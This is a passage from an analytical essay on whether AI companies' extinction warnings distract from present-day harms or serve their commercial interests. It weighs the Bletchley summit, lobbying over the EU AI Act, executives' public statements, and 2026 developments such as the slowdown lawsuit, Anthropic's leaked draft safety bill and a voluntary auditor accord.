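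In an open letter to Sunak, more than a hundred civil society groups and experts called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in a London speech on the summit's first day, urging governments to address the full range of AI risks. She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

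The summit's declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, included a paragraph on present-day harms. The signatories agreed that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights all needed attention. But the joint work they planned dealt much more with frontier risks than with these harms. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies to deal with them.

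This is better evidence for distraction than anything in the surveys, because a summit has a fixed timetable and its organisers must choose what to include. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. That reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's handling of personal data is also an international matter, as the Polish complaint that Lomas covered shows.

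A better reply is that there would probably have been no summit without the alarm about frontier AI, and if so, the alarm did not cost present-day harms a place at one. Harris's government had issued its broad executive order two days earlier, so the same alarm did not stop Washington from acting on bias and fraud. To show that the summit damaged policy, a critic would need to find British work on discrimination or privacy that stalled because officials had moved to frontier safety.

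*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article also criticizes the usual list of immediate harms for leaving out much of what AI could do to people in the global South.

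## Do the companies' warnings serve their own interests?

Companies could profit from extinction talk even if it never drew attention away from present-day harms. Critics have at least three ways of profiting in mind, which are easy to confuse because each starts with a chief executive issuing a warning. But each would lead companies to act differently, so their behaviour can help to tell the three apart.

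### Three ways to profit from a warning

The simplest motive is *advertising*, since a warning about a product's power also promotes it. Vague warnings about future products suit this purpose best, because admitting that a chatbot leaks personal data doesn't help sell it. If advertising were the main motive, the companies with the most AI to sell should warn the loudest, especially when they need money, whatever their views on regulation.

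*Raising barriers* means supporting rules, such as a costly licence, that an established company can afford and its rivals cannot. A company with this plan would likely ask for binding rules in private as well as in public, and resist exemptions for small firms. Altman asked the Senate to treat small developers more lightly, which would be odd if he were trying to keep them out.

A company practices *deflection* when it calls for strict rules on systems nobody has built yet, which requires little sacrifice, and uses its reputation for responsibility to weaken or delay rules on the products it sells now. Signs of this would be private lobbying that differs from its public statements and a preference for voluntary commitments.

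The best test is how a company responds when a government proposes binding rules for the most advanced models. A company that wants barriers to competition should welcome a demanding law, while one that is deflecting attention from present harms should fight it. If critics treat every call for regulation as barrier-building and every objection as deflection, nothing a company does could prove them wrong. Deflection is also hard to tell from sincerity, because someone who honestly thinks that only future systems are dangerous would ask for the same rules.

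### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Companies had to take positions on a binding law, the EU AI Act, in the same months that their executives were warning about extinction. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. After ChatGPT came out, negotiators argued over general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which people can adapt to many uses.

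OpenAI's response to the EU's AI Act was not that of a company that wants expensive rules to keep out competitors. On 24 May 2023, the day he met Sunak at Downing Street, Altman told an audience at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply with the act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. He told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating", but he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". Two days later he tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*.

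Less than a month later, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported in Time that the company had lobbied to weaken the act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. Time had obtained documents about the lobbying through freedom of information requests. In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly told European officials that they should not class its general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have made them subject to requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* notes that amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved as its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. The final deal came in December.

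The deflection theory predicts a gap like the one between OpenAI's public and private messages. The timing is a problem for the theory, though, because OpenAI was already making its case in 2022, before the pause letter and the extinction statement, and evidently didn't need either. A regulator could also accept its argument on the merits, since the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on what people do with it. IBM's Montgomery made a similar case to the Senate.

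### What the larger companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. An earlier count, in the group's *Byte by byte*, found that 84 of 97 meetings (87%) were with corporate interests, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The earlier figure is presumably higher because it covered only part of the year. Both counts show that companies had far more access than their critics did, but not what the companies asked for or whether officials agreed.

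According to internal documents the group collected, Google, Microsoft and Meta all objected during the final negotiations to a requirement to disclose copyrighted material in training data. Google and Meta opposed reporting on environmental impact, and Microsoft wanted to report on energy efficiency instead. Microsoft also asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models.

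Most of these demands concern present-day harms, which partly fits the deflection story, but in the passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the companies complain about cost and feasibility and never mention extinction. The group argues that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms" because it gave them access to politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future. That's plausible, but the group doesn't identify a meeting or an amendment where this focus made the difference.

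In October 2023 negotiators considered a top tier of duties for "very capable foundation models", including regular checks by outside auditors. The proposal resembled what Altman had asked the Senate for, so the companies' responses were a fair test of whether they wanted rules for the most advanced systems. Microsoft argued that the act should cover only the most capable models. Google told negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of running crash tests. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement less than five months earlier. Google may have sincerely preferred tests of finished products, but its position is hard to reconcile with treating the risk of extinction as a global priority.

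### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the decisive lobbying came from two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Aleph Alpha said in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI but not the models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became Mistral's main lobbyist, wrote that the Parliament's proposed duties would in effect ban European language models.

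Both firms had access to senior politicians. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. France and Germany backed the firms' position, and Italy supported them. In the December deal, negotiators dropped most of the binding duties that the Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, such as checks on fundamental rights, but kept a set of transparency rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

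This looks like regulatory capture, and Corporate Europe Observatory explicitly calls it that. But the two start-ups argued that the act would kill innovation and leave Europe dependent on American and Chinese technology, which is a standard argument against regulating almost anything. These were the most successful lobbyists, and they did not need warnings of extinction, which counts against the view that companies used such warnings to capture the AI Act.

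Negotiators kept heavier duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. By the group's account, GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold at the time. The result wasn't a barrier to entry either, since newcomers faced lighter rules than the market leader.

A more suspicious reading is that the start-ups were fronts for the American giants. Luca Bertuzzi, a technology journalist, wrote that many people involved in the negotiations had seen the giants' lobbying fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. Even if this reading is right, the companies would have captured the law by talking about competitiveness.

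### Executives who warn and executives who don't

If warnings of extinction are good advertising, most of the technology industry isn't using them. In late 2024 Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, reviewed what technology executives had said on the subject. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction. Among the people leading the largest technology companies at the time, Lovely found that only Musk had explicitly said AI posed an existential risk.

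The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so Huang hardly needed extinction warnings to sell chips.

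Lovely's review is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot but weaker evidence about particular companies, because a young lab asking investors for billions might need a grander story than Nvidia does. Lovely thought OpenAI had probably gained more from this sort of hype than anyone else.

Altman's record supports more than one reading. The warning Blumenthal quoted to him in the Senate dated from 2015. By November 2023 Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in an essay the following September the only downside he named was disruption to jobs. If warnings were still attracting money, it would be strange to drop them as OpenAI approached profitability. But they may have helped recruit researchers and donors early on and later become a liability with regulators. Altman may also have changed his mind.

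Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and above all regulators, and noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed. Leaders of two of those companies had signed the extinction statement, so this is another case where support for the general principle did not extend to a binding rule. Lovely's evidence about private beliefs is thinner. An unnamed employee of one of the laboratories wrote that the founders' concern was "usually" genuine, but a loyal employee would say so whether or not it was true.

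The commercial-interest argument also does little to explain why academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, since they had no AI company to protect. Researchers can benefit from attention and grants, but that is very different from selling the product. Their signatures do not prove that Altman was sincere, but they mean that the case for worrying about extinction never depended on his word.

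A self-interested warning can still be true. A locksmith who says that your back door is easy to force hopes to sell you a lock, but you can check by pushing the door. The locksmith's motive is a reason to check, but it isn't evidence about the door. The same applies to executives who play down the danger, since they also have products to sell.

### Slowdowns, a leaked bill and auditors

Altman's request to Congress for light regulation in May 2025 was in line with the views of an industry whose executives had donated heavily to Donald Trump's campaign in the hope of deregulation. A year later many of them wanted rules again. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report that executives at the leading laboratories now saw Trump's improvised oversight as more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. By then the government had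 imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. None of the three mechanisms is needed to explain this change, because companies that face unpredictable government orders will often prefer written rules, whatever they believe about extinction.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, reversing the trend Lovely had described in Altman's statements. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior laboratory staff, who complained of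 competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The lawsuit describes another way to profit, closer to a cartel. If four rivals agree to develop new models more slowly, each can spend less without losing ground to the other three. The allegation is unproven, and a slowdown would be a poor way to keep out competitors because it would give companies outside the agreement time to catch up. Amodei had openly asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, though Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

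Suspicion of the companies' motives has also spread beyond their critics on the left. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, questioned why industry leaders were making them and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

In October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department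 would need to persuade a federal court, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires courts to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER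 Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to rewrite the draft bill's wording on state laws. In a statement, he said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises that statement.

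The draft only loosely fits the charge of deflection. It would replace stronger rules on catastrophic risk with weaker ones, but it would leave state civil-rights and child-safety laws alone. Its cheap, self-certified audits would not keep out small competitors either. Hashim's explanation, that Anthropic wanted protection from a government that had already targeted it, is simpler. His complaint also reverses the 2023 criticism, because the people angriest with Anthropic take catastrophic risk very seriously and accuse the company of failing to act on its own warnings. The laboratories do not lobby as a bloc. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

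The accord that leading AI companies have signed with the Trump administration also includes outside checks. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord goes further than Microsoft wanted to in Brussels in 2023, when it asked for the mention of independent experts to be removed from the text. But each company will choose its own auditor, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

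Of the events of 2026, this voluntary promise best fits the deflection argument, because it might head off a law. But Meta and Nvidia made the same promise as the laboratories, although Zuckerberg and Huang had spent years dismissing the danger, so a company evidently doesn't need to warn about extinction to benefit from such an accord. The case for deflection would be much stronger if the signatories started citing their auditors as a reason for Congress to drop the FRONTIER Act.
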